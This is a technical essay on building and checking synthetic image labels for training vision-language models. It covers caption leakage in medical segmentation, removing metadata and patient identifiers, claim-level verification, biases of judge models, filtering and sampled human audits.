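*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (Nataraj, Das and colleagues, November 2026) measured leakage more thoroughly, in models that receive a medical image and a short caption and outline a lesion in the image. The caption is part of the input, so this is the kind of leakage in which the input reveals the answer.

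Nataraj and colleagues use the term extent leakage for captions that give the model the approximate size of the correct outline. One colonoscopy caption, for example, reads "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". A template took the number, size and location from the mask, the reference outline also used to score the model's answer. "Small" means the mask covers less than 8% of the image, "medium" 8% to 30%, and "large" 30% or more. Nataraj and colleagues worked out this rule from the captions, and it matches 2,617 of the 2,633 captions they checked. Breast ultrasound captions follow the same template. Chest X-ray captions also reveal the approximate size, because annotators listed the affected lung zones and checked them against the masks.

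They edited the captions for two published models and scored the outlines with Dice, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let $D(t)$ be the average score with captions $t$. For one attribute $a$ of the caption, such as the size word, the three measures are

$$G = D(\text{full}) - D(\text{empty}), \quad S_a = \frac{D(\text{only } a) - D(\text{empty})}{G}, \quad N_a = \frac{D(\text{full}) - D(\text{without } a)}{G}.$$

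The text gain $G$ is the improvement from the full caption over the fixed text "a medical image". Sufficiency $S_a$ is the share of that gain that remains when the caption keeps only $a$, and necessity $N_a$ is the share lost when only $a$ is missing. On the BKAI-IGH colonoscopy images, the score was 54.6 with the empty caption and 79.2 with the full one. It was about 77.2 with only the size word and about 60.2 with only the size word missing.

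The table gives the results for one of the models, MedCLIPSeg. Its last column comes from a caption-only test.

| Test set | Text gain (points) | Sufficiency of extent words (%) | Necessity of extent words (%) | Lesion area predicted from caption ($R^2$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kvasir-SEG, colonoscopy | 9.1 | 87.7 | 51.8 | 0.70 |
| CVC-ClinicDB, colonoscopy | 10.9 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 0.54 |
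| CVC-300, colonoscopy | 15.5 | 85.9 | 67.2 | 0.24 |
| BKAI-IGH, colonoscopy | 24.6 | 92.0 | 77.2 | 0.59 |
| CVC-ColonDB, colonoscopy | 12.7 | 98.3 | 68.2 | 0.71 |
| BUSI, breast ultrasound | 14.0 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 0.60 |
| QaTa-COV19, chest X-ray | 23.2 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 0.77 |

On colonoscopy and chest X-ray, the extent words alone recovered 84% to 98% of the gain. Deleting them removed only 52% to 77% of it, because other words partly repeat the information. Nataraj and colleagues tested the second model, RecLMIS, only on the chest X-rays, with similar results: the extent words alone recovered 88% of the gain, and deleting them removed 58%.

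Caption words other than the size word had little effect. Colonoscopy captions reduced to the colour gave worse results than an empty caption, and calling the polyp a "rock" did not reduce performance. The models followed the size word even when it was wrong. The average predicted area roughly doubled from "small" to "medium" and again from "medium" to "large". "Tiny" and "enormous", which do not appear in the training captions, also produced areas consistent with their meanings.

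Some of the gain did not depend on the caption matching the image. On colonoscopy, captions from the wrong images recovered about 40% of the gain, though that estimate is very uncertain (5% to 59%, allowing for frames from the same video). Without a caption, MedCLIPSeg marked too much of the image as polyp. On images from hospitals that weren't in its training data, it marked 12.3% of the average image, compared with a true figure of 6.8%. With a caption from another image, it marked 5.7%. A student trained on synthetic labels could also improve by learning what is typical, which is another reason to train a control on shuffled labels.

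The ultrasound captions also leaked the diagnosis. Of the 65 captions for images with a lesion, 30 give it, always correctly. The size word and diagnosis together recovered about 70% of the gain, compared with 31% for the size word alone. A simple word search would have found the diagnoses.

For the caption-only test, Nataraj and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of the lesion's area from the words and word pairs in the caption. They scored its predictions on captions it had not been fitted to, using

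$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{total squared error of the predictions}}{\text{total squared error of always guessing the average}}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the caption was no help. The captions scored between 0.54 and 0.77 on six of the seven test sets, while shuffled captions scored zero or less. On the remaining set, CVC-300, the score was only 0.24 because 58 of the 60 captions contain the word "small", which therefore hardly distinguishes one lesion from another. The model still relied on the word there, so a low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of leaks.

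### Retraining on edited captions

Editing captions at test time shows what a trained model relies on, but not how it came to rely on it. Nataraj and colleagues therefore retrained MedCLIPSeg on edited captions, three times for each version. The table gives average Dice scores, calculated from their results for individual runs. "Extent words" are the size word in colonoscopy captions and the lung zones in chest X-ray captions.

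| Training captions | Colonoscopy, tested without caption | Colonoscopy, tested with full caption | Chest X-ray, tested without caption | Chest X-ray, tested with full caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.8 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Extent words deleted | 72.2 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Only extent words | 69.7 | 75.3 | 67.5 | 81.9 |
| Captions from other images | 73.0 | 72.4 | not run | not run |
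| Empty caption for every image | 72.7 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Extent words at test time did not affect models trained without them, so the dependence comes from the training captions. Training on the original captions, rather than on captions without the extent words, also made models worse at outlining lesions from the image alone, by 2.4 points on colonoscopy and 11.3 on chest X-ray. The loss appeared in every pairing of individual runs. On breast ultrasound the loss was 8.4 points, and the size word accounted for only part of it.

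Nataraj and colleagues conclude that when the caption supplies the lesion's size, the model learns less about size from the image. Its poor results without a caption are probably not due just to the caption being missing, because models trained on captions from other images had never received an empty caption either, and they did well without one.

The share of the gain that each version kept is less certain, because the runs varied a lot. With the original chest X-ray captions, the text gain ranged from 10.9 to 19.1 points over three runs of the same recipe. The caption-only score ranked the edited versions correctly within each dataset, but it couldn't predict the gain across datasets. Colonoscopy captions without the size word scored 0.37 and kept 37% of the gain, whereas X-ray captions without the lung zones scored 0.47 and kept only 9%.

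These captions came from templates and annotators, not language models, and the models also received them at test time. A student model that learns to write descriptions normally has no caption at test time and has to guess the leaked fact. The 84% to 98% range therefore can't be applied to a student model trained on paintings or radiology images. The method carries over more easily, since a developer could train one student on full labels and another on the same labels without the historical claims, then compare how accurately they describe what is visible.

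### What each remedy misses

Suppose a teacher writes this about the invented painting: "In this canvas of 1887, a widow in a grey shawl holds the letter that brought news of her husband's drowning." The table shows what might remain of the sentence after each of five remedies.

| Remedy | Possible result | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold the catalogue entry | "A woman in a grey shawl holds a folded letter." | The teacher recalls facts or misidentifies objects |
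| Forbid names and dates in the prompt | "A widow in a grey shawl holds the letter that brought news of her husband's drowning." | The story remains |
| Mask names and dates afterwards | "In this canvas of [date], a widow in a grey shawl …" | The story remains, and the student may learn to write blanks |
| Rewrite in general terms, without the image | "In this nineteenth-century canvas, a grieving woman holds a letter." | The grief remains, and the visible shawl is gone |
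| Keep only what the image supports | "A woman in a grey shawl holds a folded letter." | The checker accepts too much |

Only withholding the metadata rules out copying. For example, in the lists of bird traits that Cagliyan and colleagues compare with their own, some earlier systems, which draw on traits proposed by language models, include a bird's breeding range or diet, while phrases taken from captions of photographs are mostly about colours and markings. However, a teacher without metadata is more likely to get names wrong. According to *Z-Image* (2025), a report on an image generator, giving the captioning model metadata greatly reduced its errors in naming public figures, landmarks and events.

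Bans and masks act on words, so they work best when the leaked fact always takes the same form, but even then they can fail. One of Nataraj and colleagues' deletion rules, based on the caption template, missed the lung-zone phrase in 443 chest X-ray captions. Replacing names with general terms makes captions read better than leaving blanks does, but the general terms can also leak information. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Conceptual Captions dataset, where a caption about Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Tennessee became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". The word "pop" can still leak information, because a photograph of a man with a microphone may not show what kind of music he sings.

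A language model can rewrite a label more flexibly, using a caption-only test to find what still needs changing. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* has prompts for both steps. One asks a model to guess personal details from the text, and the other asks a model to generalise the text without inventing anything. For image labels, this process could remove details that are visible in the image. For example, the rewriter would have to leave out the watches in *The Persistence of Memory* to stop anyone from identifying the painting from its label.

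The rewriter needs the image, or at least a list of what is in it, to tell a visible clue from a leaked one. In *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning*, rewriting captions from their text alone made the trained captioning model worse. Removing the object detector from the full system lowered the score from 98.5 to 79.8 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones.

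The last remedy in the table comes closest to the definition of a good label. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it in a prompt that allows a name from the image's title only if the teacher could infer it from the image. But a teacher given the title *View of Delft* may easily treat Delft as inferable from the image, even if it could not have recognised the city without the title.

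A developer could help remove leaked information by requiring a visible cue for every name and deleting names that have none. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) prompts a model to list the visible cues from which a person could name the answer, excluding general descriptions such as "a tall church". That prompt gives the model the answer, so a stricter version would first ask a model without the metadata to name the subject. Even if the teacher can name it, the student might not, especially if the student is much smaller and has never encountered the painting.

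### Personal identifiers

Medical text needs a stricter rule. A label can include a visible detail that identifies a painting, but it may have to omit one that identifies a patient, even if that detail is accurate and useful for training.

A hospital should also remove names, record numbers and addresses from its reports before the text reaches the teacher model. If the teacher runs on another company's servers, removing names from the finished labels is too late, because the company already has them. Running the teacher inside the hospital, as MAPLEZ allows, avoids the transfer, but the teacher can still copy a name into a dataset that the hospital later publishes.

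Software that finds names won't catch every detail that could identify a patient. In a small town, a patient's age, job and unusual injury may be enough. These details, called quasi-identifiers, are harder to remove than names because some are medically relevant. A patient's age affects how a doctor reads an X-ray, so replacing an exact age with a ten-year range may be better than deleting it. Charpentier and Lison's attack suggests testing a sample of cleaned reports by having someone try to fill the gaps using whatever an outsider could obtain.

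Images can also contain personal details, such as a name printed in the corner of a scan. Leaving these out of the labels doesn't stop the student from reading them. In *Beyond Output Suppression*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,000 images that combine a face with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. They trained models to reply as if the personal details weren't there, and with most training methods the models rarely disclosed them in normal use. But when given the first few words of the original model's reply, the trained models often completed it with the personal details.

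This seems to be because training changed what the models wrote more than what they took from the image. Most of their internal visual features stayed about the same. Cao and colleagues propose further training that makes the features of an image with personal details resemble those of the same image without them. If a developer is still assembling the dataset, it is easier to black out the printed details before training.

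### Removing too much

A label that leaves out every name can't contain a wrong one, but a student trained only on such labels may never learn to recognise specific people, works or places. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in 2023. They trained models on the same images with three kinds of captions: the original web text, synthetic captions from an earlier captioning model, and a fusion of the two. In their published examples, models trained on the web text or the fused captions identified celebrities, famous artworks and the locations of events, while the model trained on synthetic captions gave only generic descriptions.

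Yu and colleagues call this "world knowledge loss". They trace it to the captioning model, which was trained on datasets like Conceptual Captions, where general terms had replaced the names. However, in the main experiments they froze the students' language models and trained only the part that connects them to the image encoder, so the language models must have kept whatever information they had about celebrities. The students lacked training in connecting that information to pictures. This is less serious than losing the information itself, and some training on names might repair it.

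The evidence for lost knowledge consists of examples rather than counts. Yu and colleagues tested models on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The model trained on synthetic captions got 43.2% right, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on web text and 49.8% for the one trained on fused captions. The questions cover topics such as counting and spatial relations, so the gap doesn't measure knowledge of names. Some of the gap comes from questions about reading text in images, where the model trained on synthetic captions got 12.9% right and the one trained on web text got 34.1%.

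The fused captions reintroduced leaked information. A language model wrote them by combining the web text with the synthetic caption, without receiving the image. One fused caption mentions the release of an "Honest Game Trailer" for Minecraft, which is news about the video rather than a description of the image. Another includes a horse trailer's model year and the length of its living quarters. Fusion improved the student models' scores on most tests, but these captions also train the models to state facts that aren't visible in the image.

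Later results also support keeping some outside knowledge. Models trained on *BLIP3-KALE* (2024), which adds facts from web text to synthetic captions, consistently did better than the baselines, although the captions still contained hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of at least 6.2% over 15 tasks when they replaced web text with knowledge-rich captions of the same images. Their captions are also longer and cleaner than the web text, so the gain can't be attributed to the names alone. A direct test would compare two sets of captions that differ only in whether they include the names the image supports.

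Keeping names in captions is more important for image generators than for models that describe pictures. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), captions without world knowledge often lead a generator to depict named subjects inaccurately. A generator receives the caption as input, so it must be able to depict the Eiffel Tower when a user types the name, whereas a model that describes pictures has to work out the name from the image.

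Names and descriptions can go in separate labels. In experiments with BioCAP, Zhang and colleagues got the best results when every species had both its name and synthetic captions as separate training texts. A painting dataset could do the same by pairing each image with two questions, one about who painted it and one about what it shows. The student model would still have to guess the artist of an obscure harbour scene, but only when asked, and its description could be limited to what is visible, such as the boats.

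## Checking, correcting and filtering labels

A label without leaked information can still be false, repetitive or in the wrong language. Checks for these faults range from text searches, which take almost no effort, to expert review. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, because they leave fewer bad labels for the more demanding ones.

### Mechanical rules

Software can find many faults without the image. In their survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a common sequence for text datasets, which standardises the characters, identifies the language and then removes near-duplicates. To find these, the software can break each text into a set of short word sequences and compute the Jaccard similarity of two sets,

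$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If two different paintings have nearly the same label, at least one of the labels is probably vague or wrong. But two photographs of the same beetle may deserve nearly the same label, so the threshold has to suit the collection. Other simple rules also raise false alarms. MMArt's filter for non-Latin characters, for example, would drop a label that correctly copies a Greek inscription.

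Repetition across a whole dataset is hard to notice by reading a few labels. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured it in captions for training image generators by counting how many start with one of the dataset's 100 most common five-word openings. Of the captions released with PD12M, a public image collection, 91% do. Every caption in another set, PixelProse, starts with a stock phrase, because its creators prompted the teacher to write "This image displays:".

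A list of banned openings catches only the phrases its writers thought of. When Oh and colleagues asked a Qwen model for a detailed caption with no further guidance, many of its captions started with a phrase containing "richly detailed". That phrase wasn't on their list, but counting the most common openings revealed it.

They also computed the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. This share falls as a dataset grows because common phrases recur. For PixelProse and a similar set, it was 13% to 14% in samples of up to a million captions but 40% to 49% in a sample of 4,494, so the measure is only useful for comparing samples of the same size.

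Repetitive labels aren't necessarily less accurate. Oh and colleagues had the same Qwen model caption the same photographs with a plain request and with their own prompt, which asks for the main subject first and then the rest of the scene. The plain request produced captions with a common opening 60% of the time, compared with 14% for their prompt. Yet two judge models found that a slightly smaller share of claims was unsupported in the plain captions (2.2% and 4.5%, compared with 3.0% and 6.6%). A developer who chose the less repetitive set would get more errors per claim, but also about a third more claims in the captions' first 64 words.

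### Meta's rewritten video captions

It can be hard to tell which fault is hurting the student, as Meta's results with synthetic captions show. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image and video encoders on Facebook and Instagram posts. Adding synthetic captions to users' own captions improved video-text matching by 6%, but training only on synthetic captions lowered accuracy by 4% on Kinetics, a test of recognising actions in videos.

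Some of the captions were repetitive or too long, so the team had a small Llama model rewrite them from their text alone. In one prompt, they asked it to rewrite each caption "vividly" in under thirty words. The rewriting improved the matching of videos to texts by another 4% and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by 0.2%. The rewriter couldn't catch hallucinations because it didn't see the video, and asking for vivid writing may well add some.

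Mishra and colleagues give two explanations for the 4% drop in accuracy on Kinetics. They first suspect repetition, which they found in about 3% of captions. Later they report that under 1% of captions in total have hallucinations, repetition or excessive length, and they attribute the drop to the loss of hashtags, which often name the action in a video. The second explanation is more convincing, because faults in so few captions would be unlikely to cause a 4% drop, and accuracy recovered when the team also trained on the hashtags, with equal weight. Checking the captions' wording would not have revealed this problem, because the captions lacked information the student model needed.

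### Image-text similarity

The next check, in order of computation required, discards an image and its label if a CLIP-type model gives the pair a similarity score below a threshold. This works for gross mismatches, such as an advertisement for shoes under a photograph of a beach. Mishra and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.25 to image captions from users' posts. The filter and a change to the training loss together raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the filter.

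Similarity scores are much less useful for long labels. CLIP reads only 77 tokens, and more than 99.8% of Oh and colleagues' captions are longer than that, so an error near the end doesn't affect the score. LongCLIP, a later version, reads 248 tokens, but about a third of the captions are longer still. Cutting captions short can also change which dataset looks better. With full captions, LongCLIP matched photographs to Oh and colleagues' captions about as often as to a rival set (90.8% and 90.7%). When the team cut all captions to 64 words, the rates were 85.9% for their captions and 89.7% for the rival set.

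A longer text window doesn't solve the problem, because a single vector still represents the whole label, and one false detail among thirty barely changes it. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) compared captions from a Qwen model with captions from CapMAS, which checks and corrects its captions claim by claim. A judge model rated 78.8% of claims correct in the Qwen captions and 84.7% in the CapMAS captions, but their average similarity to the image was almost the same, at 0.698 and 0.700. Detailed descriptions written by people averaged only 0.662, so a strict threshold would have discarded many of those first.

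### Checking one claim at a time

To find a false detail in a long label, a developer has to check the details separately. Suppose a teacher writes this about the invented painting of the woman with the letter:

> A woman in a blue shawl stands at a window with a folded letter, and a cat sleeps on the sill. She is a widow. The scene is quietly moving.

A language model first splits the caption into claims. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) sensibly requires each claim to state exactly one fact and make sense by itself, so "she" becomes "the woman". A vision-language model then tests each claim against the picture, and a language model edits the caption to match the results.

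| Claim | What the picture shows | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman stands at a window. | A woman at a window | Keep |
| The woman holds a folded letter. | A folded letter in her hand | Keep |
| The woman wears a shawl. | A shawl | Keep |
| The woman's shawl is blue. | A grey shawl | Change to "grey" |
| A cat sleeps on the window sill. | An empty sill | Delete |
| The woman is a widow. | No evidence either way | Delete |
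| The scene is quietly moving. | A matter of opinion | Leave out of the test |

The corrected caption reads "A woman in a grey shawl stands at a window with a folded letter."

The last two claims need a policy. The *IntroConformal* prompt omits opinions that can't be verified from the image, but these untested opinions can stay in the caption if the final step edits the original. The prompt also removes hedges, so "possibly a chapel" becomes "a chapel". This makes the claim easier to test but penalises a teacher for expressing uncertainty.

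*BalCapRL* (2026) gives a workable standard for inferences such as "widow". The claim must be true, and a person must be able to point to the thing itself or to visible evidence for it. Puddles are enough for "the road is wet", and a wedding dress and veil are enough for "bride", but two adults and a child aren't normally enough for "family". "Widow" fails here, though it might pass if the woman wore mourning dress.

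Deleting a claim is safer than correcting it. If a label calls a grey object blue, the checker only has to recognise that "blue" is wrong to delete the claim, but it must also identify the right colour to correct it. However, deletion makes labels less complete, and neither method adds anything the teacher overlooked.

To reduce omissions, CapMAS starts with five captions of the same image. It merges them, splits the result into claims, tests each one and rewrites the caption from the claims that pass. In Jain and colleagues' tests, this improved accuracy but not coverage, since readers of the captions could answer about 60% of questions about the images either way. The process took 115 seconds per image, compared with 8.7 for a single caption. At that speed, one processor would need about 99 days for a collection the size of MMArt. Another count in the same work found that the corrected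 captions still contained an average of 7.0 false claims out of 29.3.

Jain and colleagues' own approach improves the captioning model instead. They trained it to match its internal representation of each image to that of a separate image encoder, without using captions as targets. Its accuracy then reached 84.9% at 5.8 seconds per image. A developer could use such a model as the teacher and have fewer errors to correct later.

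### From HalluciDoctor to OVFact

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, applied claim-level checking to the training labels for LLaVA, which GPT-4 had written without seeing the images. A parser first extracted the objects, attributes and relations from each label. ChatGPT then wrote a question for each of them, and three vision-language models answered it from the image. If $a_i$ is what the label says and $a_i^x$ is the answer from model $x$, the consistency score is

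$$\mathrm{ConScore}_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{x=1}^{3} \mathcal{B}(a_i, a_i^x),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a learned measure of whether two answers to a question mean the same. If the score was below 0.5, ChatGPT removed the detail and smoothed the sentence.

With this design, the question doesn't have to reveal the label's answer. A model that would answer "yes" to "Is the shawl blue?" may still answer "grey" when asked what colour it is. The vote also cancels errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all three share, such as answering that every road has cars.

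The share of sentences mentioning an object that isn't in the image fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. Wrong relations fell from 36.0% to 20.7% and wrong attributes from 33.7% to 17.1%, while the average label shrank only from 96 to 88 words. However, other models made these measurements, not people.

The results for student models are better evidence, because they come from 500 new images that people had annotated. MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, mentioned nonexistent objects in 35.0% of its sentences after training on the original labels and 19.6% after training on the corrected ones. For a second model, the rate fell from 32.6% to 22.2%. Yu, Li and colleagues lowered both rates further, to 16.6% and 19.3%, by pasting objects into scenes where they rarely occur and adding matching labels. This was meant to stop the models from assuming, for example, that an image with a road also contains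 a car.

More recent systems can use object detectors to look for anything a label mentions. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a language model to list the objects in a caption. A detector then searches the image for each one, and a second model searches for things without clear edges, such as water or sky. A caption's precision is the share of its objects that either model finds. To measure coverage, the system also searches the image for 2,792 common things and checks how closely the caption's objects match the ones it finds. The final score combines precision and coverage, so a caption can't score well just by mentioning very little.

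Wysoczańska and colleagues found that the precision scores agreed with human judgements 72.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for ALOHa, an earlier measure. But the detection step found only 72% to 79% of the objects that people had described, so a system that deleted every object it couldn't find would remove more than a fifth of the correct ones. The score is therefore better suited to ranking captions than to deleting objects from them, and Wysoczańska and colleagues use it for ranking. It also covers only objects and their attributes, and they warn that medical images would need specialised models.

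### Judge models and their biases

A judge model can assess any claim, including claims about mood or composition that no detector can test, but it tends to accept too many of them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used as judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Majority voting among several judges didn't remove this bias.

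Suppose a judge that accepts 96% of true claims and rejects 25% of false ones checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It accepts 864 of the 900 true claims and 75 of the 100 false ones. It discards 61 claims, 36 of them true, and the error rate among the rest falls only from 10% to 8%. A developer who takes the 6.1% rejection rate as the error rate will also think the labels are more accurate than they are.

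People can check a small sample of claims to measure how often the judge accepts true ones ($r$) and rejects false ones ($s$). The developer can then estimate the real error rate $\pi$ from the rejection rate $q$:

$$\pi = \frac{q - (1 - r)}{r + s - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.061 - 0.04)/0.21 = 10\%$. But the denominator is so small that a change of one percentage point in the rejection rate moves the estimate by almost five, so a judge this lenient is of little use even for measuring quality.

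*Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that a judge tends to favour students trained on text from a model related to it. The two can be the same model, one can derive from the other, or they can belong to the same family. If GPT-4 both writes the labels and scores the students, some of the measured improvement may come from this bias. MMArt reduced the risk by using a judge from a different family than most of its teachers.

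Oh and colleagues had a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge check the same claims, which gives some idea of how much model family affects labels. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge marked as unsupported.

| Captions of the same photographs | Qwen judge | Gemma judge | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen model, Oh and colleagues' prompt | 3.0 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen model, plain prompt | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
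| LLaVA-NeXT captions | 6.9 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| PixelProse captions | 12.9 | 16.1 | 3.2 |

The Gemma judge rejected about twice as many claims as the Qwen judge in the two sets of Qwen captions, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many in the other two sets. The differences in percentage points are similar for all four sets, so the Gemma judge may simply be stricter overall, although the higher ratios for Qwen captions could also reflect favouritism. Both judges rank the four sets in the same order, so any favouritism was too weak to change the comparison. It could still affect a filter with a fixed threshold.

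When people checked some of these claims without knowing where they came from, each judge agreed with the human verdicts about 84% to 85% of the time. These figures rest on only 43 claims, and the standard error is nearly ten points. The two judges disagreed with each other most on counts and on text in the image, so those claims are good ones for people to check.

### Whether filtering improves the student

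Filtering discards the whole image-label pair instead of correcting the label, so the remaining labels have to be good enough to make up for the lost images. Wysoczańska and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 GPT-4V-written captions from ShareGPT4V. They ranked the captions with several methods, trained PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, on the highest-ranked ones, and averaged the results over three runs.

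Students trained on the top 20% to 40% of captions by OVFact score did better than one trained on the full set. With 40% of the data, the precision of the student's own captions rose by about three points and coverage stayed almost the same. Using OVFact both to select the captions and to measure the improvement is somewhat circular, but the students also mentioned fewer nonexistent objects when tested on photographs whose objects people had marked. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the captions of the student trained on the top 20% in 68.2% of cases.

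Two other filters did no better than choosing captions at random. One was ALOHa, adapted to work without human captions. The other kept the captions with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose wording was easiest for the untrained student to predict. Perplexity probably failed because many hallucinations, such as a cat asleep on a window sill, are easy for a language model to predict.

The quality that the score measures also affects the student. When Wysoczańska and colleagues ranked captions by precision alone, the student's coverage fell as they kept fewer captions. Ranking by coverage alone improved the student's coverage only slightly.

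These experiments don't show that a judge model's ratings would work as well, since OVFact relies on detectors. The result also may not hold for expert subjects. A detector that can't recognise a beetle's wing cases would give a low score to a correct label that mentions them, so the filter would remove the most expert labels first. Wysoczańska and colleagues cite a similar problem with CLIP-type models, where filtering the training data has lowered accuracy for languages and cultures that are rare in it. When images are as scarce as expert descriptions, correcting a label is usually better than discarding it along with its image.

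### TagLLM

Tags are easier to check than captions because each tag is already a single claim. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, used this to build TagLLM, a system that labels objects in everyday photographs. They estimate that a model can tag images for as little as a thousandth of the cost of human annotators.

Qwen3-VL's errors depended on how the question was asked. When given a list of objects and asked which were present, it identified most of the objects in the image but also named absent ones that often appear in similar scenes. When it answered yes or no for one object at a time, it made fewer false claims but missed more objects. Asking about each object separately also took about 14 times as long on COCO, which has 80 categories.

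TagLLM combines the two. Xie and colleagues first grouped categories that often occur together and asked a model which members of each group were present. They then asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate. For this second step, they also had GPT-4o clarify ambiguous names, such as "orange", which can be a colour, and "tie", which can be any knot. The clarified prompts included what kind of thing the category is and which similar things it doesn't include.

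To test the tags, Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on them and compared it with one trained on human tags. They scored both by mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. TagLLM reduced the gap between model and human tags from 2.5 points to 0.5 on COCO (about 80%), and from 3.7 points to 1.4 on Objects365, a harder collection (about 60%).

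Classifiers trained on TagLLM's tags did almost as well as those trained on human tags, even though many of the tags differed. On Objects365, TagLLM's tags had an F1 score of 68% against the human tags. Some of the disagreements must be human errors, because the classifier trained on TagLLM's tags did better for some categories.

The main limitation is that Xie and colleagues removed every Objects365 category with 100 or fewer examples, which left 251 of 365. They did this because classifiers do badly on such rare categories however good the tags are. This makes the comparison clearer but leaves out the kind of category that matters most when identifying rare species or diseases. They also tested only everyday photographs.

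### Human audits

Most datasets are far too large for people to read in full, so auditors check a random sample. If they find 10 errors in 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, but another 200 labels would probably have given a different figure. For a share $\hat p$ of errors in $n$ labels, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

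At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$), the range is 2.7% to 9.0%. Halving its width takes about four times as many labels. For example, with 40 errors in 800 labels, the range is 3.7% to 6.7%.

Small audits are good for finding serious problems but not for comparing two fairly accurate datasets. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* includes an audit of 100 question-and-answer labels made with GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Of these, 95 matched their images, so the real error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Only 83 followed the instruction about format, which software could have checked for many of the instructions.

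The interval doesn't account for auditors' mistakes or doubts. In Oh and colleagues' human check, none of the 111 judgements about their own captions was a clear "no", but 22 were "uncertain". The error rate is 0% if the uncertain claims count as correct and 20% if they count as wrong, so auditors should decide how to count them before they start.

A random sample also contains too few examples of rare classes to estimate their error rates well. Suppose a rare beetle makes up 1% of the images, and 60% of its labels are wrong, compared with 3% for everything else. The overall error rate is then 3.6%, which looks acceptable. A sample of 200 labels would include two of the beetle on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. If the labels are for training a model to describe rare beetles, the audit would miss the most important problem.

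The solution is to draw a separate sample from each class that matters. The developer can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each class's error rate $\hat p_k$ by the class's share of the dataset $w_k$, so that $\hat p = \sum_k w_k \hat p_k$. The samples can't be too small, because a small sample may contain no errors by chance. If 9.5% of a species' labels were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors.

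## How errors in the labels affect the trained model

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can do very different damage to a student model. Suppose a teacher model gets the colour wrong in 10% of its labels for beetles. If it gives a different wrong colour each time, the student can still learn the colours from the other 90%. If instead every error is a green beetle labelled black, the student learns to label green beetles black too.

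### Random and systematic error

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random error as variation in labels that has no particular direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from the right answer. A teacher can make random errors because an image is ambiguous or because its word choice is partly random. Systematic errors often come from biases in its training data.

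Take a teacher that estimates the length of beetles from photographs. If its estimates are too long by $b$ on average and also vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ estimates is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With a bias of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 6 mm, the mean squared error is 40 mm² for one estimate, 8 mm² for the average of nine and 4.36 mm² for the average of a hundred. It never falls below 4 mm², because averaging reduces only the random part of the error.

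Something similar happens with words. If 70% of the labels for a green species are "green" and the rest are spread evenly over ten other colours, "green" becomes the student's most probable word. If 60% are "black", the most probable word is wrong, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce the error. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a similar condition for classifiers: within each class, the correct label must be more common than every wrong one, by a margin that depends on the training. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) uses much the same idea in a proof about a rare case, which the learner keeps getting wrong as long as wrong labels for it outnumber right ones. A rare beetle with 60% of its labels wrong could easily fail to meet this condition even if only 3.6% of all labels in the dataset are wrong.

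Random errors average out only if the student always writes its most probable word. A student that samples its words would still name the wrong colour 30% of the time in the "green" example.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) measured the effect in models that classify text. Let $P$ be the correct distribution of labels for each text, $P_S$ the distribution of the teacher's labels and $\hat P$ the student's predictions. The student's expected error then splits into

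$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\right].$$

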